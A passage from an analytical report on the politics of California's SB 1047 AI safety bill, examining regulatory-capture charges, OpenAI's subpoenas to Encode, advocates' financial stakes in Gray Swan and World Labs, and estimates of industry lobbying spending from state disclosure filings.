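Cultural capture is harder to rule out because from the outside it looks the same as persuasion. A legislator who acts on a convincing argument from friends may have been captured or may be right, and the friendship alone doesn't show which. To meet Carpenter and Moss's test, the critics would have to show that the bill's duties were bad for Californians, which is what the two sides disagreed about. Ball's complaint about one-sided advice was also truer of 2023 than of 2024. By the time the Assembly voted, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz, hundreds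 of startups and several members of Congress had given legislators their objections to the bill, and a majority voted for it anyway.

### David Sacks and the billion-dollar claim

A related accusation arose in Washington after the bill failed. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, attacked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and said the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks was accusing a company of seeking commercial gain, whereas Chau and Ball, in the earlier charge against CAIS, had accused donors and activists of imposing a belief.

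Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called Sacks's claim "a convenient line" for the White House and some of Anthropic's competitors, and judged from years of covering companies that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, weren't faking their concern. He also quoted a safety advocate, Liron Shapira, who agreed that they were sincere but thought the company was hypocritical for building the technology it warned about. Their sincerity doesn't settle the matter, since a company can believe in a rule and also profit from it. But SB 1047 is a poor example for Sacks, because Anthropic spent the summer of 2024 asking for the bill to be scaled back, which a company trying to capture it would not have done.

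The next month Sacks returned to the subject of the donors. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he described as a billion-dollar network of groups funded by effective altruists. Sacks took the figure from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with catastrophic AI risk. She traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and concluded that the movement was "a top down one".

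Weiss-Blatt's map shows how few large donors the field has, but its total is a poor measure of lobbying because it includes university labs and technical research as well as advocacy. The Action Fund's income up to the end of 2024 was less than 0.5 per cent of the billion. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent of Americans, and attributed the gap to "propaganda money". A comparison between countries with such different politics, media and economies can't isolate the effect of a few foundations' grants.

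Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that AI had "enormous potential" and also posed unprecedented risks, and that it supported nonpartisan work on managing them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave a stronger reply. He said that most people who fear AI worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If the donors had bought public opinion, the public would probably share their fears.

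### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI pursued the question of who funds safety groups through a lawsuit in which it was the defendant. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home at dinner time with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents. Calvin was by then general counsel of Encode, formerly Encode Justice, which had three full-time employees. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its conversion from a nonprofit, and Encode had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. Encode was also campaigning for Wiener's successor to SB 1047, SB 53, which Newsom had not yet signed.

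Calvin kept quiet until Newsom had signed SB 53 so that the quarrel would not distract from the bill. He then accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics, as Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and that its decision to side with Musk raised "legitimate questions". OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming the company. Kwon called the subpoena a routine step in litigation.

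Kwon published the list of demands to support his case, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced it in *OpenAI #15*. Several of the nine requests were about Musk, but one asked for all of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates, and another sought "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", whether or not Musk was involved. Kwon said such broad wording was standard and that lawyers normally negotiate it down. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted "comments for harmonization with other standards". Those comments included a letter urging Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency. Calvin thought this change could have exempted OpenAI from much of the law.

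Encode refused to hand over the documents. Calvin said that Musk did not fund the group, that nobody there had ever spoken to him, and that OpenAI never replied to Encode's formal objection. Kwon said that Encode's lawyer denied having some of the material and declined to provide the rest. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had criticised OpenAI's restructuring, received a similar subpoena in Oklahoma. Johnston wrote that if the company had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

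OpenAI offered little evidence that Musk was paying its critics, though it had some reason to suspect him. Musk had endorsed SB 1047, and Hendrycks advised xAI, Musk's AI company and a competitor of OpenAI. But those links involved Musk and CAIS, not Encode. Encode's largest known donor in 2025 was Tallinn, the sort of donor that Pirate Wires had complained about a year earlier.

On 29 August 2025, a federal magistrate judge blocked OpenAI's further demands for evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion bid for the company and any part Meta had played in it, ruling that they "must wait" (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The subpoena to Encode had covered both subjects. A jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict concerned OpenAI's restructuring and did not resolve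 Kwon's question about Encode's funders. The subpoenas did lasting damage to OpenAI's reputation among nonprofits, and the Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in 2026 that they were one reason charity and foundation leaders were uneasy about the company's new $130 billion foundation.

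## Personal financial stakes: Gray Swan and World Labs

Unlike a grant, shares in the right company can make an advocate richer if a law passes. In the summer of 2024, critics accused one prominent figure on each side of SB 1047 of having such shares. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, had co-founded Gray Swan, which sells tools for testing the safety of AI models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who wrote against the bill in *Fortune* magazine, had co-founded World Labs, an AI startup funded partly by Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's most vocal opponents.

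### Hendrycks and the audit clause

Gray Swan launched publicly on 16 July 2024, after working in secret, with two products called Shade and Cygnet. Three days later, Brandon Gorrell alleged in Pirate Wires that Hendrycks had a conflict of interest, because he had helped write a bill requiring developers to hire outside auditors and his own company sold what developers would need to satisfy them. Gorrell also thought Hendrycks could gain power over the whole industry if Gray Swan's tests became the standard for judging model safety.

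Hendrycks testified for the bill on 2 July, two weeks before the public could have known about Gray Swan. Gorrell doesn't say whether Wiener or the committee knew about the company privately. If they didn't, they couldn't take his shares into account when judging his advice. That possibility is the most serious part of the case against him.

The audit clause had changed several times by then. In the version the Senate Judiciary Committee considered in April, the state would have accredited outside parties to certify that developers were complying. In June, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this scheme "optional" and proposed making it compulsory. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. Accreditation would have been valuable to any company that got it.

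That version lasted a few weeks. The 3 July text, published as the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), dropped both the certificate and the accreditation. Instead, developers would hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 to report on their steps to comply, any breaches, and their internal controls. Pirate Wires first reported that a state office could designate the auditors, which was roughly true of the June version, and later corrected the article.

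Hendrycks replied to his critics on 17 July. He compared the audits to those done by the accounting firm PwC, in which auditors ask "did you actually do the stuff you said you did" and not "was your testing good enough?" He added that Gray Swan had no plan to offer the audits and that he wasn't involved in any such work there.

His comparison fits most of the clause, since the report on internal controls closely resembles a financial audit. But the auditor had to check compliance with the whole section, including a requirement that the developer identify tests "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that the model was safe to release. An auditor probably couldn't confirm this without forming some view of whether the tests were good enough.

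Gorrell, however, wrote that a firm like PwC could only audit data that developers had already collected, and that they would collect it with a tool like Shade. Gray Swan could therefore profit without being the auditor. This is his best point, because the bill required developers to test their models regardless of who later audited them.

The bill would probably have brought Gray Swan little extra business, though. In June the Assembly committee's staff estimated that a covered model would need roughly ten times as much computing power as any existing model. The first customers the law created would therefore have been a few very large companies with their own safety teams. None of the June, July or August versions required developers to buy their tests from an outside company, as a clause written for Gray Swan's benefit would be expected to do. The company could still have gained indirectly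 if the law had persuaded investors that safety testing was about to become routine. It also had business that didn't depend on the bill, including a UK government contract worth about £129,000.

### The divestment and the $20 million figure

Nine days after its launch, Gray Swan (2024) said that it held no position on SB 1047, would never be an auditing company, and would not design its products to meet the bill's audit requirements. Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict".

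Hendrycks's Gray Swan stake seems to have been worth far less than the roughly $20 million sometimes cited. The figure comes from Scott Alexander, who wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Hendrycks "gave away ~$20 million in AI company equity" after trolls used it to discredit his lobbying. Alexander explains in a footnote that the Gray Swan shares were worth nowhere near that much, and that the $20 million was equity in Elon Musk's company xAI that Hendrycks says he turned down. Neither Alexander nor Gray Swan gives a value for the shares he gave up.

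Hendrycks also told Time that he held no equity in xAI and took a salary of $1 a year to avoid conflicts of interest. Goldman (2024) reported in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that when he became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels training data, he said he had no equity there either and would earn $12 a year. These are his own statements, but a person who was mainly after money would hardly have made these choices. They are weaker evidence against Gorrell's other charge, that Hendrycks wanted influence, because he remained an adviser to all three companies.

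The divestment also can't show what Hendrycks was thinking while he still owned the shares. The public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI that CAIS organised in May 2023 is better evidence of his motives. It came more than a year before Gray Swan's launch, so he already had reasons to want a safety law before there was a company to promote.

Later changes to the audit clause show how easily people can draw the wrong conclusion from a financial stake. The Legislature's final version moved the first audits from 2028 to 2026 and required auditors to follow state regulations. Wiener probably made these changes in August, after Hendrycks had announced that he was divesting. If Hendrycks had kept his shares, his critics would surely have cited the earlier date as proof that he was steering the bill, even though the amendment could have had nothing to do with him. The same may be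 true of the compulsory audits themselves, which the Assembly committee's staff presented as one of several amendments to "clarify and strengthen" the bill. The sponsors may have asked for the audits, but Gorrell cites nothing linking them to Hendrycks or Gray Swan.

The final bill's conflict-of-interest rule for the Board of Frontier Models probably wouldn't have covered this case. A company that only sold testing tools would have been neither a developer nor an auditor, so its owner could apparently have sat on the board as the AI safety expert.

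### Li and World Labs

Li is known for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures that helped start the current wave of AI. Her startup, World Labs, was public knowledge, at least in outline, three months before she wrote about the bill. On 6 May 2024, *The ‘godmother’ of AI is getting into the startup game* (Goldman, 2024) cited a Reuters report that its investors included Andreessen Horowitz and Radical Ventures, a fund where Li was already a scientific partner. In July the *Financial Times* reported that World Labs had raised about $100 million at a valuation of more than $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li reportedly raises $100M for new spatial intelligence startup* (2024). By the end of September the company had announced itself and put its total funding at $230 million, with Andreessen Horowitz among the lead investors, according to Silicon UK's *Pioneering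 Researcher Raises $230m For ‘Spatial’ AI Start-Up*. Li's own share of the company isn't public.

Li's connection to Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) predated the investment. When the firm announced its backing, it wrote that it had known Li for nearly two decades and that she "has advised the firm on AI many times". *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024) describes Casado, one of the firm's partners, as "a particularly forceful voice" against SB 1047 among venture capitalists. These ties make Li less independent of the campaign against the bill than she looked, but they also make it more likely that she and the firm simply agreed.

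*‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024), published in *Fortune* on 6 August, argued that the bill would damage the public sector, universities and "little tech" while leaving the technology giants better placed. The author line introduced Li as a computer scientist and the "Godmother of AI". Neither this line nor the article mentioned World Labs, Andreessen Horowitz or Radical Ventures, and the page still had no note about them in February 2026. Li had founded a new startup, so she was part of the "little tech" she was defending, and readers should have been told.

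The omission mattered because opponents of the bill relied on her standing as an academic. Lovely notes in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that members of Congress cited the article in a letter against the bill, and that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called Li "California's top AI academic and researcher". Lovely complains that Li's billion-dollar startup and its backer were mentioned "nowhere in Fortune" or in the congressional statements. The article did leave them out, but the magazine had named the investors in a newsletter in May, though few of the article's readers would have remembered that item three months later.

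Hendrycks gave up his shares in response to criticism, whereas Li kept her company. Fortune (2024) reported that on the day of the veto, Newsom proposed that Li lead a group of researchers to design new guardrails for AI. This time it mentioned World Labs and its $230 million in funding.

### What the bill would have meant for World Labs

SB 1047 would not have applied to World Labs in 2024, because the company had reportedly raised about $100 million in total when Li wrote her article, and the bill's cost threshold for a single model was roughly the same amount. The bill could have affected the company indirectly if, as Li predicted, large developers had stopped releasing open models that startups build on.

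The bill might still have affected World Labs in the longer term. The company has since raised $1 billion and, according to The Decoder, was reportedly in talks at a valuation of around $5 billion. It may now be able to afford a $100 million training run. Investors who valued it at over $1 billion in 2024 were betting on that kind of growth, so they may have cared about a rule for companies much bigger than World Labs was then.

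Li's main argument about open models was mostly wrong. She wrote that the bill required a "kill switch" in every model over the threshold and that this would devastate open-source development. The July text did require developers to be able to shut down a covered model, but for copies of the model (which the bill classed as "derivatives"), the duty covered only those they controlled, not those other people had downloaded. In an open letter to Li, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went through her claims one by one and wrote that her article didn't fit his understanding of the bill.

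A mistake like this is poor evidence of a financial motive. The California Chamber of Commerce had made a similar complaint by June, and the bill's wording was confusing enough for people to misread it in good faith. Li's concern for universities also predated her article. That spring she had asked President Biden for a "moonshot investment" in computing power and data for public research, an idea she repeated in the article. Her financial stake is a good reason not to treat her as a neutral academic witness, but it doesn't show that she disbelieved what she wrote.

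Nor does it show that Li changed the bill. In August the Legislature narrowed the shutdown duty so that it covered even the original model only if that model was "controlled by a developer". The change suited startups that used open models and came within weeks of her article, but Wiener had been hearing the same objection from business groups and open-source developers for months.

### Other opponents' holdings

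Andrew Ng, the Google Brain founder, told Fortune that there were sensible proposals for regulating AI but that SB 1047 was "not one of them". He also runs AI Fund, which builds and invests in AI startups, so he had a general interest in how California regulated them. His critics haven't publicly identified a company in the fund that the bill would have helped or harmed, which they would need to do to show a conflict over SB 1047 in particular.

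Scott Alexander noted on Astral Codex Ten that Pelosi's portfolio was weighted towards AI. He called this a conspiratorial explanation for her opposition to the bill and offered simpler ones, such as her many friends and donors in the technology industry. He also considered Ron Conway, a billionaire investor and Newsom ally who reportedly lobbied against the bill. Conway had some AI investments, but no more than many people who stayed out of the fight, and Alexander couldn't decide whether money or conviction explained his opposition.

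Alexander's post also contains a rough test of how much the holders of large technology stocks had at risk. The day before the veto, prediction markets gave the bill a 33 per cent chance of becoming law. If investors had expected the law to hurt AI companies, share prices should already have fallen by about a third of the expected loss, and the veto should have reversed that fall. But shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose an average of about 0.5 per cent, the same as the Nasdaq index.

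This makes it unlikely that the bill threatened a large part of those companies' value, or of Pelosi's portfolio. It can't rule out a loss of several per cent, which could be hidden because these shares often move by a per cent or two in a day for no obvious reason. It also doesn't apply to World Labs, a private company with no daily share price.

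## What the tech industry spent on lobbying against the bill

Technology companies don't have to report what they spent on lobbying against SB 1047, but their filings help bound the amount. In the first nine months of 2024, eight companies and business groups paid outside lobbying firms about $805,000 for work that included the bill. If those firms divided their time evenly among the bills they listed, SB 1047's share was about $116,000. Google reported spending $10.7 million in one quarter that summer, but most of that paid for advertisements about a different subject. The industry spent much more on AI rules after the veto.

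### How the disclosure system works

Lobbying firms and employers of lobbyists both file quarterly reports in Cal-Access, California's lobbying database. An employer's report gives one spending total for the quarter and lists the bills and agencies the employer tried to influence. A firm's report lists its clients, with the fee and the bills for each.

Neither report shows how much was spent on any single bill. Employers only have to disclose their total for the quarter, according to CalMatters (2024), a nonprofit newsroom that covers state government. A company that reports $300,000 and 30 bills might have spent $10,000 on each, or nearly everything on one of them.

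The state also doesn't require lobbyists to disclose which offices or staff they met, or employers to disclose which lobbyist worked on which bill, according to LAist's *Special interests poured more than half a billion dollars into California lobbying* (2025). Most reports don't give a position on the bills either. The California Land Title Association did give its positions, and listed SB 1047 under "Oppose".

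The lists of bills can be out of date too. Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm working for Amazon, named SB 1047 in its report for October to December 2024, although Newsom had vetoed the bill on 29 September. TechEquity, a Bay Area nonprofit that campaigns for stricter rules on technology, still listed it for the first three months of 2025. Both probably copied an old list into a new form. The Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), the state's political ethics agency, chooses lobbying firms for audit by a drawing, so nobody may ever check a mistake like this. *Lobbyist Firms Results* (2025) names the firms drawn for audits of their 2023 and 2024 reports.

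Lobbying filings for July to September 2024 were due on 31 October, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024). That quarter covered the Assembly vote, the final Senate vote and most of the lobbying of Newsom. Anyone who wanted to know what companies were spending while he decided had to wait until a month after the veto.

### Which companies named the bill

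Meta and two technology trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), named SB 1047 in their reports for each of the first three quarters of 2024. California Target Book, a political data service that sorts Cal-Access reports by bill, includes their filings in *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act*. IBM and Microsoft named SB 1047 in the second and third quarters. Amazon's outside lobbyists named it starting in the second quarter, and a firm working for the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) named it in the third.

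Snap, which runs Snapchat, listed SB 1047 in its lobbying report for January to March but not in later reports. Some organizations that listed the bill had no obvious connection to frontier AI, including the Association of National Advertisers and the education publisher Pearson. A listing shows only that an organization lobbied on the bill, perhaps just by asking a legislator's staff what it would do.

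KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* lists OpenAI among the bill's opponents and reports that the company hired its first Sacramento lobbyist in the spring of 2024, but doesn't give its spending. *Lies and deception*, a critical essay Lovely co-wrote with the newsletter Transformer, reports that Andreessen Horowitz hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, but doesn't give the fee. That hire may have mattered more than the fee would suggest, since a lobbyist who already knows the governor can charge the same as one who doesn't.

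These names are only part of the opposition. Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* cites a Senate tally of more than 150 organisations and individuals opposed to the bill, more than three times as many as supported it. Many of them probably only signed a letter, which costs almost nothing and doesn't require a lobbyist.

### What outside lobbyists received

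Amazon used many lobbying firms. California Target Book's *SB 892* lists a payment of $34,500 from Amazon to Pinnacle Advocacy for work on six bills from July to September 2024. An even split would put $5,750 toward SB 1047, but the actual amount could be anywhere from close to zero to the full $34,500, depending on how much of Pinnacle's work was on that bill.

Four other firms listed SB 1047 among the bills they lobbied on for Amazon that quarter. California Target Book's *AB 1008* shows that Amazon paid Ballard Partners $60,000 for six bills and some work on alcohol policy, California Advisors $60,429 for 20 bills, and Boot Advocacy $37,500 for 12. California Target Book's *SB 1327* adds Campbell Strategy & Advocacy, which received $60,000 for ten bills. Amazon paid the five firms a total of $252,429. Dividing each firm's payment evenly among its listed bills would put about $27,900 toward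 SB 1047.

The table below shows the same calculation for eight companies and business groups. It counts payments to outside firms whose reports named SB 1047 and at least one of four other technology bills from 2024: SB 892 on state contracts for AI, AB 1008 on privacy, SB 1327 on a tax to fund local news, and SB 976 on children and social media. A dash means there was no such payment.

| Client | Jan–Mar 2024 | Apr–Jun 2024 | Jul–Sep 2024 | Ceiling for SB 1047 | Even-split estimate |
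|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | – | $96,382 | $252,429 | $348,811 | $37,100 |
| Meta | $48,000 | $32,000 | $79,250 | $159,250 | $29,800 |
| Chamber of Progress | $30,000 | $25,000 | $45,000 | $100,000 | $8,800 |
| Dropbox | – | $36,000 | $36,000 | $72,000 | $18,000 |
| Snap | $57,255 | – | – | $57,255 | $3,400 |
| IBM | – | $14,000 | $28,000 | $42,000 | $12,800 |
| CalChamber | – | – | $15,000 | $15,000 | $3,000 |
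| Salesforce | $10,500 | – | – | $10,500 | $2,600 |
| **Total** | **$145,755** | **$203,382** | **$455,679** | **$804,816** | **$115,500** |

Including four more clients would raise the ceiling by about $225,000, to just over $1 million. They are Pearson, the information company Thomson Reuters, the identity-checking company Socure, and the Civil Justice Association of California. None of them stated in their reports whether they opposed the bill.

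Even the higher figure is small by Sacramento's standards. LAist counted roughly $540 million in spending on lobbying the state government in 2024, across organisations of every kind. Bloomberg Government's *Energy, Tech Led Lobbying Spending of $545 Million in California* (2025) gives a slightly higher total. Such totals often differ because employers amend their reports after the deadline.

### Why the estimate could be wrong

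Lobbying fees often aren't tied to particular bills, though the even split assumes they are. Amazon paid Pinnacle $34,500 in both the second and third quarters, although two of the six bills on the firm's list had changed. Meta paid another firm, Public Policy Advocates, $52,083 in the second quarter, when SB 1047 wasn't on the firm's list, and only $31,250 in the third, when it was. These fees look like retainers, which a client pays to keep a firm available. If so, adding SB 1047 may have cost the client nothing extra.

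This also makes the table's summer surge misleading. Most of Amazon's apparent increase came from lobbyists it already employed, who began naming the bill among the subjects they worked on. Amazon's payments to firms that named SB 1047 rose from $96,382 in the second quarter to $252,429 in the third. But two of those firms, Ballard and Campbell, were already working for Amazon on other subjects in the spring, for $125,000. Counting the same five firms in both quarters, Amazon paid $221,382 in the spring and $252,429 in the summer, a rise of only 14 per cent.

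An even split also treats every bill as equally important. Many of these clients were fighting AB 2930, a bill against discrimination by AI systems, at the same time. KQED reports that nearly 100 companies opposed AB 2930, including Blue Shield of California and Pfizer. It was the more immediate threat to companies that used AI but didn't build large models, so SB 1047's real share of their lobbying spending may have been smaller than the estimate.

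IBM probably spent more on SB 1047 than the table shows, because the table assigns the bill only a third of IBM's third-quarter payments to its outside firm, Kahn, Soares & Conway. That quarter, the firm reported lobbying legislators on three bills but the governor's office only on SB 1047, and IBM's payments to it doubled from $14,000 to $28,000. This is the clearest sign in the eight clients' reports of spending aimed at the bill.

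Estimates of Meta's spending on SB 1047 depend heavily on which list of bills is used. The company spent nearly $366,000 on lobbying in the third quarter, according to LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* (2024). Its own report named 30 bills, which comes to about $12,200 per bill if the total is divided equally. Splitting the fees of its two outside firms instead gives about $22,500 for SB 1047 in the same quarter. Both figures are rough estimates, and the true amount could be far from either.

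The table also omits any firm that lobbied on SB 1047 but on none of the other four bills, and a company that cared only about frontier AI might have hired such a firm. In-house lobbyists are missing too. Capitol Weekly found that lobbying firms received about $632 million in 2023 and 2024, while LAist's totals for all lobbying in those years add up to roughly $1,025 million, so outside firms received about three-fifths of the money. If the eight clients were typical, including in-house lobbying would raise their ceiling from $805,000 to about $1.3 million.

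Each company's total lobbying spending sets a firmer limit on what it could have spent on SB 1047. Amazon's total for the third quarter was $918,000, its highest on record. Its lobbyists were also working on alcohol, warehouses, privacy and the news tax, so it must have spent much less than that on the bill.

### Google's $10.7 million

Google reported $10.7 million in lobbying spending for the third quarter of 2024, the largest quarterly total by any organisation in a decade, according to CalMatters. It had averaged about $261,000 a quarter over the previous two. Google opposed SB 1047, which reached its final votes and the governor's desk in the same period, but the timing alone does not show how much of the money went toward fighting the bill.

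Most of the money went toward fighting two other bills, which would have made large technology platforms pay for journalism. AB 886 would have required them to pay news outlets a fee or negotiate a price. SB 1327, the news tax, would have raised $500 million a year, according to an estimate by its author, State Senator Steve Glazer. Google paid $7 million to CCIA and $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association, and the two groups spent $9.7 million on media consulting and ran television and social media ads against the bills. In August Google agreed to provide $55 million over five years for a newsroom fund and $70 million for an AI accelerator, and both bills died.

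CCIA's report could mislead anyone who looks up SB 1047 in Cal-Access. The trade group spent about $7 million that summer and listed SB 1047 among 25 bills for the quarter. An even split would assign $280,000 to SB 1047, more than twice the estimate for all eight clients in the table, but that money paid for advertisements about something else. The taxpayers' group, which received the rest of Google's advertising money, didn't list SB 1047.

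The same $7 million also appears twice in the public record, once when Google reported paying it to CCIA and again when CCIA reported spending it. LAist warns that its statewide total includes this kind of double counting, because the data don't show whether a payment went to another organisation that files reports.

Excluding advertising, Google spent about $1 million that quarter, which is the most it could have spent on lobbying against SB 1047 through the channels the state tracks. Its report covered more than 30 bills, the governor's office and several agencies, so an even split would put about $30,000 toward SB 1047. But the $1 million was almost four times what Google normally spends in a quarter, and CalMatters reported that some of its lobbying money went towards fighting Wiener's bill, without giving an amount. CCIA spent about $400,000 of its own money on dozens of bills in all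 of 2024.

Wiener's own account is consistent with a small figure. He told LAist that Google's lobbying in the Capitol on his bill "was not a tidal wave of activity" and that the company's effort was "much more online and on social media". Wiener had every reason to portray the corporate campaign against him as huge, so his answer is good evidence that Google's lobbying in the Capitol was modest. It also means that the filings miss part of Google's effort, because reports built around lobbyists' fees show little of what a company does on social media.

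Campaign contributions were another possible route of influence. On 13 September, two weeks after the Legislature adjourned, Google gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor. The legislators had already voted on SB 1047, and Newsom wasn't among the recipients. The money might have rewarded allies or built goodwill for the next session, but it can't have bought votes on this bill unless somebody had promised it beforehand, and LAist reports no sign of that.

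### How this compares with the sponsors

The Action Fund, the bill's best-funded known sponsor, paid outside lobbyists $501,237 in 2024. The comparable figure for the eight clients in the table is $804,816. Both figures are upper limits on what was spent lobbying on SB 1047, because the Action Fund's includes lobbying in Washington and the eight clients' includes work on dozens of other bills.

The companies appear to have spent less than the sponsors under the even-split estimate. If the Action Fund spent only half of its lobbying money in California, and all of that on SB 1047, it would have paid about $250,000, more than twice the $115,500 estimated for the eight clients. The half is a guess, but the reasoning is sound, because a small group with one main bill spends a much larger share of its budget on that bill than Amazon does.

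The table leaves out Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, and most of the companies' own staff. Adding them would probably put the opponents ahead, though not by the enormous margin the bill's supporters often assumed. Each side most likely reported spending between a few hundred thousand dollars and the low millions on lobbying over SB 1047.

The companies' main advantage was that they already had lobbyists in place. Amazon had five firms on retainer before SB 1047, and Meta's lobbyists knew the committees from years of fights over privacy and social media. The Action Fund had to build its operation from scratch within about a year. A company that already pays for access can oppose one more bill at almost no extra cost, so the amount it spends on that bill is a poor measure of how hard it lobbied.

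### Lobbying and election money after the veto

Technology companies spent about $39 million on influencing California politics in 2025. That total covers all subjects, so it isn't comparable to the estimates for SB 1047, but AI was a growing part of their work. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote AB 2930, was carrying a bill on AI companion chatbots that year. In Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, she said she had "never had an entity hire new lobbyists to come on at the last minute". OpenAI, which had no Sacramento lobbyist before 2024, had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with links to the Democratic Party by August 2025, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

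Washington was a bigger lobbying market than Sacramento. Lobbying firms in Washington earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most, and OpenAI and Anthropic had some of the biggest increases. None of this money paid for lobbying in Sacramento, but a federal law overriding state AI rules would have served opponents of bills like SB 1047 just as well.

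The larger change was a move into elections. In August 2025 two new super PACs appeared, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns but can't give money to candidates. Meta set up one, Meta California, for state politics. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, backed the other, Leading the Future. Transformer described their shared mission as discouraging AI regulation "at all costs", which is a critic's summary, but both groups were plainly meant to help candidates who wanted lighter rules.

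By April 2026, Leading the Future had more than $51 million in the bank, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had just given it $25 million, about 30 times the table's upper limit for the eight clients' combined payments to outside lobbyists.

The other side also found a corporate donor in Anthropic, which announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards on AI. The gift was about eight times what the Action Fund spent in 2024. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) and can keep its donors' names private, so the public knows of this gift because Anthropic chose to announce it. Super PACs must report their donors, which is how Andreessen's and Horowitz's contributions became public.

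This election money is weak evidence of how SB 1047 failed, because all of it came well after the veto, and the two super PACs didn't exist until about eleven months later. The same is true of donors' spending for or against Wiener in his run for Congress, announced in October 2025. At most, the money is evidence of what each side learned from 2024. The opponents had won by persuading one governor after losing in both houses of the Legislature, and a super PAC lets them influence who sits in those houses.

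## The claim that tech money defeated the bill

Supporters of SB 1047 saw the veto as the last step in AI companies breaking a promise. OpenAI, Google and Meta had told the White House and other governments that they would test their most powerful models for dangerous capabilities. The bill would have made that promise a legal duty, and all three opposed it. Newsom, who had taken large donations from technology investors and whom many people expected to run for president, then vetoed it. Transformer titled its piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, and Lovely called the veto "the result of a tech industry pressure campaign".

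The companies had promised to test their models. Wiener reminded Zoe Lofgren, a House Democrat from Silicon Valley, of this in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), writing that the heart of the bill was to make the largest labs perform the evaluations "that they have repeatedly committed to perform". But they had not promised to answer in court if they tested carelessly. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice thought this difference explained the opposition. "Liability is alien to tech," he told CalMatters, whose report appears in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. Supporters could fairly answer that a promise means little without a penalty for breaking it.

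The accusation fits the bill's loudest opponents less well. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator are investors and had made no testing pledge. Anthropic had made one, but it eventually told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

### The venture capital campaign and the jail claim

Lobbying reports suggest fairly modest spending on both sides, but they leave out much of the opposition's work. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) fought the bill with open letters, newspaper articles and podcasts. It spoke for "little tech", although Lovely pointed out that it had invested in OpenAI and Facebook and that Marc Andreessen sat on Facebook's board. It hired Newsom adviser Jason Kinney as a lobbyist. The governor had attended Kinney's birthday party at the French Laundry restaurant in breach of the state's COVID rules. According to The American Prospect, Y Combinator also hired a lobbyist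 with close ties to Newsom, having never formally lobbied in California before.

Y Combinator also circulated a letter, signed by more than 130 startup founders, warning that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". White and Korte reported for Politico in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) that founders questioned Wiener at a Y Combinator event in July, where Andrew Ng made a surprise appearance to attack the bill. Wiener said he had asked Y Combinator for advice in 2023, before almost anyone else, and was still waiting for detailed suggestions.

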